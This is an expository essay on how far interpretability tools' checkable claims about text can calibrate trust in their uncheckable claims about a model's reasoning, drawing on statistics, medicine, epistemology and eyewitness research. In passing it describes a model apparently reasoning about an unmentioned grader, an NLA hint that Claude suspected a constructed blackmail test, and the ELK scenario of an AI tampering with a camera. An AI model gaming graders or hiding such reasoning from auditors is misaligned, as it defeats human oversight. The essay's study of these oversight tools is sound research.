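# Using checkable claims to calibrate trust in uncheckable claims from explanation tools

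## What explanation tools claim, and which claims can be checked

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the lists based on the tokens that came before. The list at one layer and one position in the text is called an activation. It encodes what the model has computed by that point, such as the topic, the grammar, and perhaps a prediction about who is writing, but a person can't read any of this by looking at the numbers.

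An explanation tool, usually itself a language model, takes the activations of another model, the target model, and describes them in plain language. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that such descriptions are common in audits before a model's release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, researchers used them to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. If the descriptions were right, the developer badly needs to know, but there is no transcript of that reasoning to check them against.

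The same tools also make statements about the text the target model was reading, which anyone with the text can check. A reader could therefore grade a tool on its checkable statements and use that grade to judge how far to trust the rest. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on how the tool produces each kind of statement.

### How a natural language autoencoder learns

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with an activation inserted where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short snippets describing the activation. The reconstructor receives only those snippets and outputs a list of numbers that estimates the original activation. Neither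 copy receives the text that the target model was processing.

Starting with plain copies does not work, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and at first writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both halves a warm start. They cut passages of text off at random points and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to list the features a language model would most rely on to predict the next words, focusing on what it must be "thinking about". Claude Opus 4.5 guessed these features from the text alone, without seeing any activations. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to produce the lists from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the lists. They acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and brings in biases they did not study carefully.

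One example is a passage about a purge at the Korean royal court in 1519, which breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's list mentions the formal chronicle style, the move to a cabinet meeting the next day, and a truncated name that has to continue as "Joseon Dynasty". Every item describes the text or what ought to follow it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 study from MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, also says that the guesses in general are, in practice, descriptions of the text. The style of these lists persists through the later training, which is probably why the NLA mixes remarks about the text with remarks about what comes next.

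After the warm start, the verbalizer and reconstructor train together. The verbalizer writes an explanation of an activation $h$, the reconstructor turns the explanation into an estimate $\hat{h}$, and both learn to reduce the squared distance $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which gives it a higher reward for explanations that lead to better estimates. Another training term keeps the explanations close to the warm-start style so that people can still read them. In some early runs without a warm start, the explanations became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

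The usual reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect recovery scores 1. The warm start alone gives about 0.3 to 0.4, and full training took Anthropic's NLAs to between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error that remains is 30% of what guessing the average would leave.

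The reconstruction score does not measure whether the verbalizer's text is true. A false sentence lowers the score only if it moves the estimate away from the activation, which it may not do. The MATS researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by telling Claude to fill the warm-start lists with false statements about the text and then training as usual. The resulting NLA still wrote almost nothing but falsehoods, yet it scored 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one. One explanation they offer is that most of the score comes from a few true details, in particular the last word of the text, which Claude kept quoting correctly even when it invented everything else. The experiment used one small model and a small training set, but it is enough to show that a high reconstruction score can't be taken as a sign of accuracy.

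Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that an explanation can identify a state without explaining what it does. For example, an explanation might tie a state to apologetic vocabulary, such as "unfortunately", and add that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The claim about vocabulary identifies the state and may be enough for the reconstructor to recover it. The claim about breaking bad news gently characterizes what the state does, which is mostly what auditors want to know. Replacing that claim with a false account of the state's purpose would change the reconstruction score only as far as the new wording happened to shift the reconstructor's estimate.

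### Asking a question instead

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) prompt theirs with a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question. They add the target model's activations to the oracle's own at the placeholders. In one test, the target model has learned to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word that it must never state. The researchers ask the oracle, "What is the secret word?"

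Unlike an NLA, an oracle is trained on about a million examples with known answers, so its training rewards it for being right. Some examples are questions about the instructions the target model was following, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a passage, and in the rest the oracle must give the words just before or after the activation. The answers all come from text or labels that the researchers already had. Nobody has known answers about a model's private plans, so an oracle is extrapolating when it answers questions about them.

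The question put to an oracle can also make its answer less reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle asked whether the target model has inferred that a user speaks Russian could guess a plausible answer from the question, whereas an NLA gets no such cue. Anthropic's summary of the oracle work warns that a target model may represent several clues about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, and that the oracle may combine the clues itself. Its answer would then reflect its own inference rather than the target's. Karvonen and colleagues also note that training does not teach an oracle to express uncertainty, so it will often answer even when its confidence is low.

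### One explanation, taken apart

Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They ran the NLA on the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The first five rows below list some of the explanation's statements, and the sixth gives the conclusion the researchers drew from it.

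| Statement | What it is about | How it fares |
|---|---|---|
| This is playful, informal verse | The text | True |
| There is a header reading "Foolish poetry!" | The text | False |
| The text includes "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer" | The text | False |
| The last word before the line break is "rabbit" | The text | False: the line ends in "grab it" |
| A joke or rhyme about a rabbit will probably follow | The expected continuation | The next line bears it out |
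| The model has already settled on "rabbit" as its rhyme | The model's plan | No record to compare it with |

A reader can check statements about the continuation against what the model went on to write. A correct forecast is weak evidence about the model's state, though, since anyone who has read "carrot" and "grab it" might think of a rabbit. A wrong forecast does not prove that the statement misdescribed that state, because the model produces only one of several continuations to which it gave a high probability. These statements are best counted separately from the other kinds.

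Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model plans to rhyme with "rabbit" from snippets of the explanation that keep returning to rabbits, though no snippet states the plan. In other cases the explanation states the uncheckable claim directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language announcement, describes a safety test in which Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer. Claude declined and never voiced any suspicion of a test, but the NLA's explanation included the line "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Rereading the transcript can't settle whether Claude suspected this.

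### True of the text, encoded, used

The claim that the line ends in "rabbit" is wrong about the text, but it may still reflect something real in the model, which, according to the researchers, was preparing to output that word. A claim can therefore be accurate in three senses. It may be true of the text. The information it states may be encoded in the activation, so that a suitable decoder could recover it. Or the target model may use that information, so that changing it would change the output.

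Philosophers have made similar distinctions. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that part of a model represents a property of its input. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property.

Encoding without use is common enough that Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the distinction between encoding and use one of their five principles for drawing conclusions about a model's mechanisms. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from small models that process sequences of brackets. The researchers could decode how deeply the brackets nest, a distance measure, and which open bracket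 must be closed next. Erasing the directions that carried depth and distance made almost no difference to performance, but blocking the model's attention to the bracket that must be closed next severely impaired it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) adds that whether encoded information is used can depend on the layer. In dialogues about research planning, the partner's level of expertise was decodable from early layers but had no causal effect there, and began to drive the output only past the network's midpoint. An explanation tool reading an early layer could therefore report the expertise correctly even though it had no effect on the output at that layer.

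Testing whether a model uses the information in an explanation requires an intervention. For the couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the target model's activation at the line break. At high enough steering strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, though the steering succeeded only about half the time. They concede that an edit containing the word "mouse" might simply promote that word. The experiment therefore supports a link between the explanation and the rhyme, but is weaker evidence that the model planned the rhyme.

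Tests of these tools also differ in whether they check claims about what the text contains or claims about what the model uses. In one of the original NLA evaluations, the target model is given about thirty multiple-choice questions in which a small square always marks a right answer or always a wrong one, and the explanation has to reveal which, a fact about the text. Bazzani and Mossing used the same squares to test a claim about use. Their model is given thirty questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked, and the explanation has to show whether the mark caused the model's mistake. They determined the correct answer by removing the misleading mark and running the model again. Experiments like this can make a claim about use checkable, but someone has to design them, and for a hidden motive it may be unclear what to remove.

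Comparing an explanation with the text tests only whether it is true of the text, so an explanation that is right about the model can fail. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. A tool that reported a verb there would fail the check against the sentence, even though it correctly explained the model's error. A similar case arose at Anthropic, where early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA explanations indicated that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The text did not support that claim, but the researchers later found faulty training data that would account for the model making this assumption. The prompts had been translated into English while the responses were left in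 the original language.

Claim accuracy, the share of a tool's checkable claims that are true of the text, can understate the tool's fidelity to the target model, because a tool that correctly reports the model's misreading of the text is marked wrong. It can also overstate fidelity, since the tool may piece together true statements about the text from fragments recoverable from the activation without reporting anything further about the model's state. Misreadings by the model are unlikely to explain most of the false claims. A capable model given one line about a carrot has probably not misread it as containing a white jacket, so it is more likely that the tool invented the jacket.

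### The question as the NLA researchers put it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that since readers cannot take an NLA's verifiable claims literally, "it is natural to have similar concerns about their unverifiable claims" about the model's cognition. To study the errors, they have a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the verifiable claims from explanations and judge each one against the text. In the Korean material, for example, one explanation included the false claim that the text referred to a source called the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean title of the dynasty's annals. The researchers state that these results cover only claims about the input text. They also delete claims one at a time to see how much the reconstruction suffers. That test has the same limit because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, none of the deleted claims was about what a state does.

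There is some reason to expect errors about the text and errors about the model's thinking to occur together. The same network writes both kinds of claim, in the same few snippets and for the same reward, so a tool that invents a header might as easily invent a motive. But in the warm start, the verbalizer learned from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which could see the text and describe it accurately but could only guess what another model would be thinking. An NLA could therefore learn to be careful about the text while inheriting guesses about the model's thinking.

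## When a checked error rate says something about unchecked claims

Checking claims against the text gives the same score to a tool that describes only the text well and to one that also describes the model's thinking well. Transfer of trust, the step from claim accuracy to belief in the uncheckable claims, therefore also requires an assumption about how accuracy on the two kinds of claims is related. Statisticians treat this as a missing-data problem, and philosophers face it when they ask how a layperson can judge an expert.

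### What checking settles on its own

Suppose a tool makes 100 claims. A reader can compare 60 of them with the text and finds that 45 are true, so claim accuracy is 75%. The other 40 claims are about the target model's beliefs, plans or reasoning. Overall accuracy is a weighted average:

$$a = c\,a_c + (1-c)\,a_u,$$

where $c$ is the checkable share of the claims (0.6), $a_c$ is the accuracy of the checkable claims (0.75) and $a_u$ is the accuracy of the uncheckable ones. Checking fixes the first term at 0.45 and leaves $a_u$ open. If all 40 uncheckable claims are false, overall accuracy is 45%. If all 40 are true, it is 85%.

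Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, derives bounds of this kind for surveys and medical studies in which some outcomes are missing. The bound on overall accuracy is always as wide as the missing share, which is 40 percentage points here, so it still rules out some values. The bound on $a_u$, the number an auditor wants, runs from 0 to 100% and rules out none.

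Checking more claims of the same kind does not help establish how accurate the uncheckable claims are. Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which do not. With 60,000 checked claims, the 75% figure would be nearly exact, but the accuracy of the uncheckable claims could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Researchers often assume that missing data are missing at random, meaning that whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what the outcome is. For the tool this would mean $a_u = a_c$, so the uncheckable claims would be 75% accurate too. Manski (2003) points out in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that this assumption is non-refutable, because no pattern in the observed data could contradict it. For the same reason, no result on the 60 checked claims can support it. In the later paper Manski argues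 that the assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomized experiment, where chance decides which outcomes go unobserved. Whether a reader can check one of the tool's claims depends on what the claim is about, not on chance.

Many assumptions are weaker than equal accuracy but still narrow the range of possible values. An auditor might assume that a tool is no better at describing reasoning than at describing text. That puts $a_u$ between 0 and 75% and overall accuracy between 45% and 75%. If the auditor instead assumes that the two accuracies differ by at most 20 points, the range is 55% to 95% for the uncheckable claims and 67% to 83% overall. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

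He also shows how to combine bounds from different groups. In his example, data on three clinicians' patients put the chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If all three groups have the same chance of survival, it must lie between 50% and 60%. An auditor could try this with batches of explanations that contain different shares of checkable claims, assuming that overall accuracy is the same in each batch. But if the tool has one accuracy for text and another for reasoning, batches with different mixes will have the same overall accuracy only if those two accuracies are equal, and whether they are equal is what the auditor is trying to find out.

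### What has to hold for trust to transfer

Applying the 75% to the uncheckable claims requires three assumptions. The first is that the same process produces both kinds of claim, so that whatever makes the tool right or wrong about the text also affects its descriptions of reasoning. An NLA uses a single verbalizer, which makes this somewhat plausible, but one network can run more than one process. A person recounting a conversation may remember the words but infer the speaker's motives, and report both in the same sentence. Similarly, a verbalizer could decode a passage's topic from the activation and then add whatever motive usually goes with such passages.

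The second assumption is that checkability is unrelated to truth once known features of the claims are accounted for. In symbols, for claims that share the features $x$,

$$P(\text{true}\mid x,\ \text{checkable}) = P(\text{true}\mid x,\ \text{uncheckable}).$$

The features might include how specific a claim is or how often the tool repeats it. If vague claims are true more often than specific ones, and the uncheckable claims are mostly vague, a reader can score vague and specific claims separately and reweight the results to match the uncheckable claims, as people who score experts do when the mix of questions changes. But reweighting only works if the checkable and uncheckable claims overlap on the feature that matters. Here that feature is probably whether a claim is about the text or about the model's reasoning. Every claim a reader can check against the text is about the text, so there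 are no checked claims about the model's reasoning to give more weight to.

The third condition is that nobody selected the tool for its score on the checked claims. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a tool, each of which gets 70% of its text claims right in the long run, and scores each version on 60 claims. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will score about 81%. Scoring that version again on fresh claims removes the effect of luck. But a selected tool may also be better at the checked claims because of a skill, such as recovering exact words, that doesn't help with the unchecked ones, and rescoring doesn't correct for this. Training a tool on answers that people can check is a much stronger form of the same selection.

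The calculation uses only the assumption about checkability. If the same process produces both checkable and uncheckable claims, that is a reason to believe the assumption. The absence of selection keeps the measured score from overstating the tool's accuracy.

### How the assumption fails in medicine

Medical researchers have long had to judge tests when they can verify only some of the results. Confirming whether a patient has cancer may take a biopsy, and doctors mostly biopsy people whose scans look abnormal. The resulting distortion in the scan's measured accuracy is called verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found this bias in 54% of them.

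*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) uses a hypothetical screening programme with 500 patients as an example.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan was abnormal in 50 of the 55 with cancer, a sensitivity of 91%, and normal in 35 of the 60 without cancer, a specificity of 58%. But three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. Begg and Greenes proposed a correction in 1983, which assumes that among patients with the same scan result, cancer is as common in those without a biopsy as in those with one. Under that assumption, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have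 cancer, so sensitivity falls to 57% and specificity rises to 91%.

The correction works only if the scan result alone decided who had a biopsy. If doctors also considered symptoms or family history, patients who had a biopsy may differ in disease risk from those with the same scan result who did not. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) note in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that the data at hand cannot show whether they do.

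Claim accuracy is closely analogous to positive predictive value in these studies, which is the share of positive results that are correct. In the example it is 50 out of 75, or 67%. According to de Groot and colleagues, partial verification leaves this figure unbiased when only the test result determines who gets verified, but not when other information about the patient plays a part. Suppose the 25 patients with abnormal scans who had no biopsy skipped it because they felt well. The true figure could then be anywhere from 50%, if none of them had cancer, to 75%, if all of them did. With an explanation tool, a "positive result" is a claim the tool makes. Whether a reader can verify that claim depends on its subject, not only on the tool having made it, so partial verification can bias claim accuracy.

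Correction also becomes fragile when few members of the neglected group are verified. In the example of Cronin and Vickers, if biopsies of the 40 patients with normal scans find one cancer instead of two, that difference of one patient out of 500 raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. In the worst case, nobody in the neglected group is verified. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* calls this "extreme verification bias" for a pair of tests. When no patient who tests negative on both has the definitive examination, researchers cannot estimate the share of sick people the tests catch or the share of healthy people they wrongly flag. An ordinary audit with an explanation tool has much the same problem, because it verifies none of the claims about reasoning.

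Using a substitute check for the neglected group can give misleading results. de Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a simple arm-extension test meant to rule out elbow fractures. Patients who failed the test were to have an X-ray, and those who passed got a telephone call a week or so later. The study treated the two checks as interchangeable. However, 181 patients who had passed also had an X-ray, contrary to the protocol. When de Groot and colleagues used these patients to correct the results, the probability that someone who passed had no fracture dropped below the 97% wanted for ruling fractures out. Comparing a claim about a model's plan with what the model wrote next is a similar substitute check. As the 181 patients show, it would help to verify some of the cases that usually go unverified, and planted facts make that possible for explanation tools.

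### A reader and a guesser

Bayesian reasoning shows more exactly what we can infer about uncheckable claims from a score on checkable ones. Imagine a tool is one of two types. A "reader" decodes from the activation both what the text said and what the model was doing with it. A "guesser" uses text inversion to recover only the text, then makes up a plausible story about the model's reasoning. Researchers can test how much of this guessing goes on by withholding the activation from a tool. Suppose both types are right on 75% of checkable claims, but the reader is right on 70% of uncheckable claims and the guesser on 30%.

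An auditor starts with even odds between the two types and checks $n$ independent claims, of which $k$ are true. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{reader}\mid k)}{P(\text{guesser}\mid k)} = \frac{P(\text{reader})}{P(\text{guesser})}\left(\frac{p_R}{p_G}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_R}{1-p_G}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Here $p_R$ and $p_G$ are the two types' accuracies on checkable claims. When both are 75%, each fraction in brackets equals 1, so the odds stay at 1:1 whether we check 60 claims or 60,000. The expected accuracy of the uncheckable claims stays at 50%, the average of 70% and 30%.

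Now suppose the guesser gets only 60% of checkable claims right. If 45 of 60 claims are true, the factor is $1.25^{45}\times 0.625^{15}$, or about 20. The odds that the tool is a reader are then 20 to 1, and the expected accuracy of its uncheckable claims rises to 68%. An auditor who thought readers were rare and started with odds of 1 to 9 would end at only about 2 to 1 and expect 58% accuracy.

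The same score was uninformative in one case and informative in the other only because the auditor made different assumptions about guessers. Under a third assumption, a good score counts against the tool. A guesser might be better than a reader at recovering the text, since all its training may have gone into that task. If a guesser gets 85% of checkable claims right and a reader still gets 75%, the odds are about 6 to 1 that a tool scoring 51 out of 60 is a guesser, and the expected accuracy of its uncheckable claims falls to about 36%. The auditor should then trust the tool's account of the model's reasoning less, even though the tool did better on the text than in the earlier cases.

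Real tools need not come in two types. More generally, a checked error rate is informative about unchecked claims if accuracy about the text correlates with accuracy about reasoning across the tools an auditor considers possible. Checking a single tool's text claims cannot establish this correlation or the 70% and 30% that the example assumed. That requires measuring both accuracies, preferably for many tools, in cases where the truth about the model's internals is known.

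### Sixty claims may carry the weight of twenty-seven

The odds of 20 to 1 assumed that the 60 claims were independent, and claims from a tool usually are not. Suppose they come from 12 explanations with five claims each. The five claims in an explanation describe the same activation, and the tool writes them together. If it mistakes a comic verse for a page from a diary, it may get the heading, the narrator and the last word wrong all at once. A standard formula from survey sampling converts $n$ correlated claims, in groups of $m$, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

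$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly claims in the same explanation tend to be right or wrong together. With $n=60$ claims, $m=5$ per explanation and $\rho=0.3$, the 60 claims give about as much information as 27 independent ones. The 95% margin of error around a score of 75% widens from 11 points to 16, so the interval now includes the guesser's 60%. The odds in favour of a reader drop from about 20 to 1 to about 4 to 1, and the expected accuracy of the uncheckable claims drops from 68% to 62%. An auditor with time for 60 checks would do better to take one claim from each of 60 explanations.

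Dependence matters for the uncheckable claims as well, because auditors are tempted to believe a claim that keeps coming back. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out when a second voice adds anything. Let $X$ be the event that one source asserts a hypothesis $H$, and $Y$ the event that another source asserts it too. The two assertions together multiply the odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}.$$

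If the second source is just as likely to follow the first when $H$ is false as when it is true, the right-hand fraction equals 1 and the second assertion adds no evidence about $H$. This holds even if the second source follows the first only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same in both cases.

Not everyone accepts this as a general principle. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that the formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples meant to make it intuitive are unconvincing. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects on practical grounds that scientists constantly depend on one another, often for good reasons, and that telling healthy dependence from herding takes knowledge of the field. The snippets of a single NLA explanation are a simpler case. The verbalizer generates them in sequence from one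 activation, each conditioned on the earlier ones, so a suspicion that appears in the first may well reappear in the third whether or not the target model had it. Agreement between two tools that learned from the same set of guesses is doubtful for a similar reason.

### Judging an expert by what a novice can check

Goldman's larger question was how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can listen to their arguments, count the other experts on each side, look at credentials, ask who has an interest in the answer, or look at track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these, and they are also the most similar to grading an explanation tool on its checkable claims.

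Goldman calls a statement esoteric when a novice can't tell whether it is true, and exoteric when the novice can find out. A novice can't score esoteric statements, and getting exoteric ones right doesn't seem to demonstrate expertise, so it is unclear how a novice could use a track record to identify an expert. Goldman's solution is that the same statement can be esoteric from one position and exoteric from another. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. If someone repeatedly gets such statements right, the novice can infer that the person has information and methods that the novice lacks.

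A correct answer is unlikely to be luck when there were many possible answers. A doctor who picks a medicine that works, for example, has chosen from tens of thousands. This suggests weighting a tool's claims by how hard they would be to guess. Correctly naming a particular Korean dynasty from a list of numbers is much stronger evidence that a tool works than correctly calling a passage "formal".

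But Goldman's track record consists of statements that were esoteric, meaning outsiders couldn't check them, when the expert made them. Anyone with the text could check a tool's claims about it from the start. Because the tool works from the activation alone, getting these claims right does show an ability, but only the ability to recover text. Forecasts of what the target model will write next fit Goldman's pattern better, because people can check them only after the model has written it. A claim that the model privately suspected a test usually never becomes checkable.

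Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, doubts that even forecasts fit well, because he thinks "It's going to rain tomorrow" was never esoteric, only not yet verifiable. The forecast of a rabbit in the carrot couplet was likewise open to any reader.

Nguyen's main concern is with fields he calls cognitive islands. Outsiders can't test expertise in such a field, and it has no link to another field where they can. Outsiders can't test expertise in particle physics directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. He suspects that morality and aesthetics lack any such link. Claims about a model's reasoning would form a cognitive island if people could only read them. Interventions such as the edit to the couplet's explanation can provide a link, because they give a claim about what happens inside the model a consequence that anyone can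 observe.

Without such links, Nguyen warns, people choose experts using the same faulty judgement that made them need an expert, and the experts they choose then confirm their mistakes. This can happen to conscientious people. An auditor who keeps the tools whose explanations of the model "make sense" could have the same problem, because those explanations would be the ones that match the auditor's own ideas of how models think.

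Levy is more sceptical about the whole project. He agrees that people use Goldman's kinds of evidence and that the evidence is relevant, but he denies that it can give a novice an initial basis for trust. In his view, people use it to extend trust they already have to new sources, so it helps those who already trust the right sources but does little for those who don't know whom to trust. With explanation tools, a novice can compare a claim with a text, but judging whether success on such claims should count towards a claim about motives requires knowing how the tool learned to make both kinds of claim.

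### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give the best-known statement of the problem in AI safety in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine a building, the SmartVault, where an AI system operates machinery that protects a diamond. The system's predictor takes the start of a camera recording and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then carries out actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or might tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

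To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering internally. So the researchers add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train the reporter only on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, but they need it for scenes where people can't be sure. An activation oracle is in almost the same position, because it is also trained on questions with known answers.

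Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. A person watching the simple scenes is always right, so both reporters answer every training question correctly. Their answers differ only when the diamond is gone and the video hides it. The two reporters correspond to the reader and the guesser with equal scores on checkable claims, and adding more simple scenes does not change the odds between them.

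If the people who label the scenes sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes. Grading an explanation tool against the text can have the same effect, since it penalizes the tool for correctly reporting the target model's misreading. Selecting tools for claim accuracy therefore slightly favors text inversion in exactly the cases where the model's state and the text differ.

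Much of the report proposes ways to favour the direct translator and then looks for a counterexample to each. Some of these proposals and their counterexamples are listed below.

| Proposed remedy | How it could still fail |
|---|---|
| A person secretly tampers with the vault and labels the scene, so that onlookers are sometimes wrong | The reporter simulates a more thorough onlooker, who checks for every trick a person could think of |
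| AI assistants help people understand more, so that people can label harder scenes | The predictor may learn things more cheaply than any process of science that people can follow |
| People adopt whichever model of the world predicts the videos best | That model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people can't use it to label scenes |
| Training penalizes complicated reporters | Translating from a huge predictor may be more complicated than simulating a person |
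| Training penalizes slow reporters | Simulating a person may take little computation on the scenes used in training |
| Training penalizes answers that clash across scenes | The reporter may learn to produce answers that look consistent |

Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing slow reporters more promising than the earlier remedies. They could not rule out a training set hard enough to make honest translation the faster method.

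A later proposal, discussed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for instance when the predictor's internal state changes. This is meant to penalize human simulators, which would be expected to make little use of that state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a random seed to choose one of the many situations compatible with the video, then describes that situation. Its answers change whenever the state changes, but they report nothing about the state. So if researchers alter an activation and the explanation changes, this shows that the explanation depends on the activation, but not that it describes the activation.

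Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they abandon a remedy as soon as they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. In the terms of the earlier example, they show that a guesser with a perfect score is possible, but they don't estimate the prior odds. They also find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, since the predictor already models the scene and translating that model into answers may be the most natural way to use it. They say it is not obvious which of the two reporters training would find.

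The story fits an NLA less neatly than an oracle. The NLA's warm start trains it on guesses from the text, which is close to training a simulator on purpose, but the later reward for reconstruction doesn't depend on an onlooker's opinion. That reward would push the verbalizer towards translation if true statements about the model's reasoning helped the reconstructor more than plausible false ones. But MATS trained an NLA to write falsehoods and it got a high reconstruction score, which is a reason not to count on true statements helping more.

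Christiano and colleagues also limited themselves to questions with clear answers, such as where the diamond is, and set aside questions about what an AI is "trying" to do. Auditors use explanation tools to answer the second kind of question. For many such questions, researchers would have to agree on what in the model would make an answer true before they could check the answers.

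## Experiments on human witnesses

Courts, like auditors, have to judge claims they can't check using the few they can. A witness to a robbery might describe the robber's beard, the crowd in the shop and the hand that held the gun, and the lawyers may be able to check only one of these against security camera footage. Psychologists can stage the robbery themselves, so they know the truth about every part of the testimony and can measure whether people who get one part right also get the others right. They have found mostly weak relationships, and a negative one between two of the tasks they studied.

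### False in one thing

The legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* holds that a witness who is false in one thing is false in everything. American courts keep a softened version. Under California's standard criminal instruction, jurors who decide that a witness deliberately lied about something significant should consider not believing anything that witness says, but they may also accept the parts they think are true. New York's instruction gives jurors a similar choice. The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore thought the maxim worthless, partly because jurors are free to disbelieve such a witness anyway. Immigration law is harsher. Under the REAL ID Act of 2005, a judge may find an asylum seeker not credible because of an inaccuracy that is barely relevant to the main claim.

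The California and New York instructions concern deliberate lies, but most false statements by witnesses are honest mistakes, like a tool's confabulations. Lawyers and jurors also apply the same reasoning to mistakes. *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* (Fisher, Vrij and Leins, 2013) reviews surveys in which lay people, police, attorneys and judges all rated inconsistency as the best sign that a witness's memory is inaccurate. A standard federal instruction to jurors is to consider whether a witness has testified inconsistently, and one manual for litigators recommends exploiting an inconsistency even if the lawyer has to manufacture it.

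### Does one error predict the next?

Brewer, Potter and colleagues (1999) tested this belief in *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy*. They showed witnesses a film of a robbery and interviewed them twice, two weeks apart, using four interview formats. They measured consistency by counting contradictions and by checking how much the two accounts agreed on details. No single measure explained more than 10% of the variance in overall accuracy, a correlation of at most about 0.32. At that correlation, knowing a witness's consistency would reduce the typical error in predicting their accuracy by only about 5%.

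In the same experiment, the researchers also sorted what witnesses said into five groups: the offender's appearance, the offender's actions, the bystanders' appearance, the bystanders' actions, and objects. Accuracy in one group did not predict accuracy in any other. Fisher, Vrij and Leins report that later studies replicated this result, and they suggest that people process the components of a complex event almost independently. For example, a witness who got a good look at the gun may have paid no attention to the bystanders.

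Inconsistency does say something about the particular statement it affects. In a 2006 experiment by Gilbert and Fisher, accuracy depended heavily on the kind of inconsistency:

| What the witness did across two interviews | Share of these statements that were accurate |
|---|---|
| Gave the same answer both times | 95% |
| Gave an answer the first time and left it out the second | 93% |
| Added an answer the second time | 87% |
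| Gave contradictory answers | 49% |

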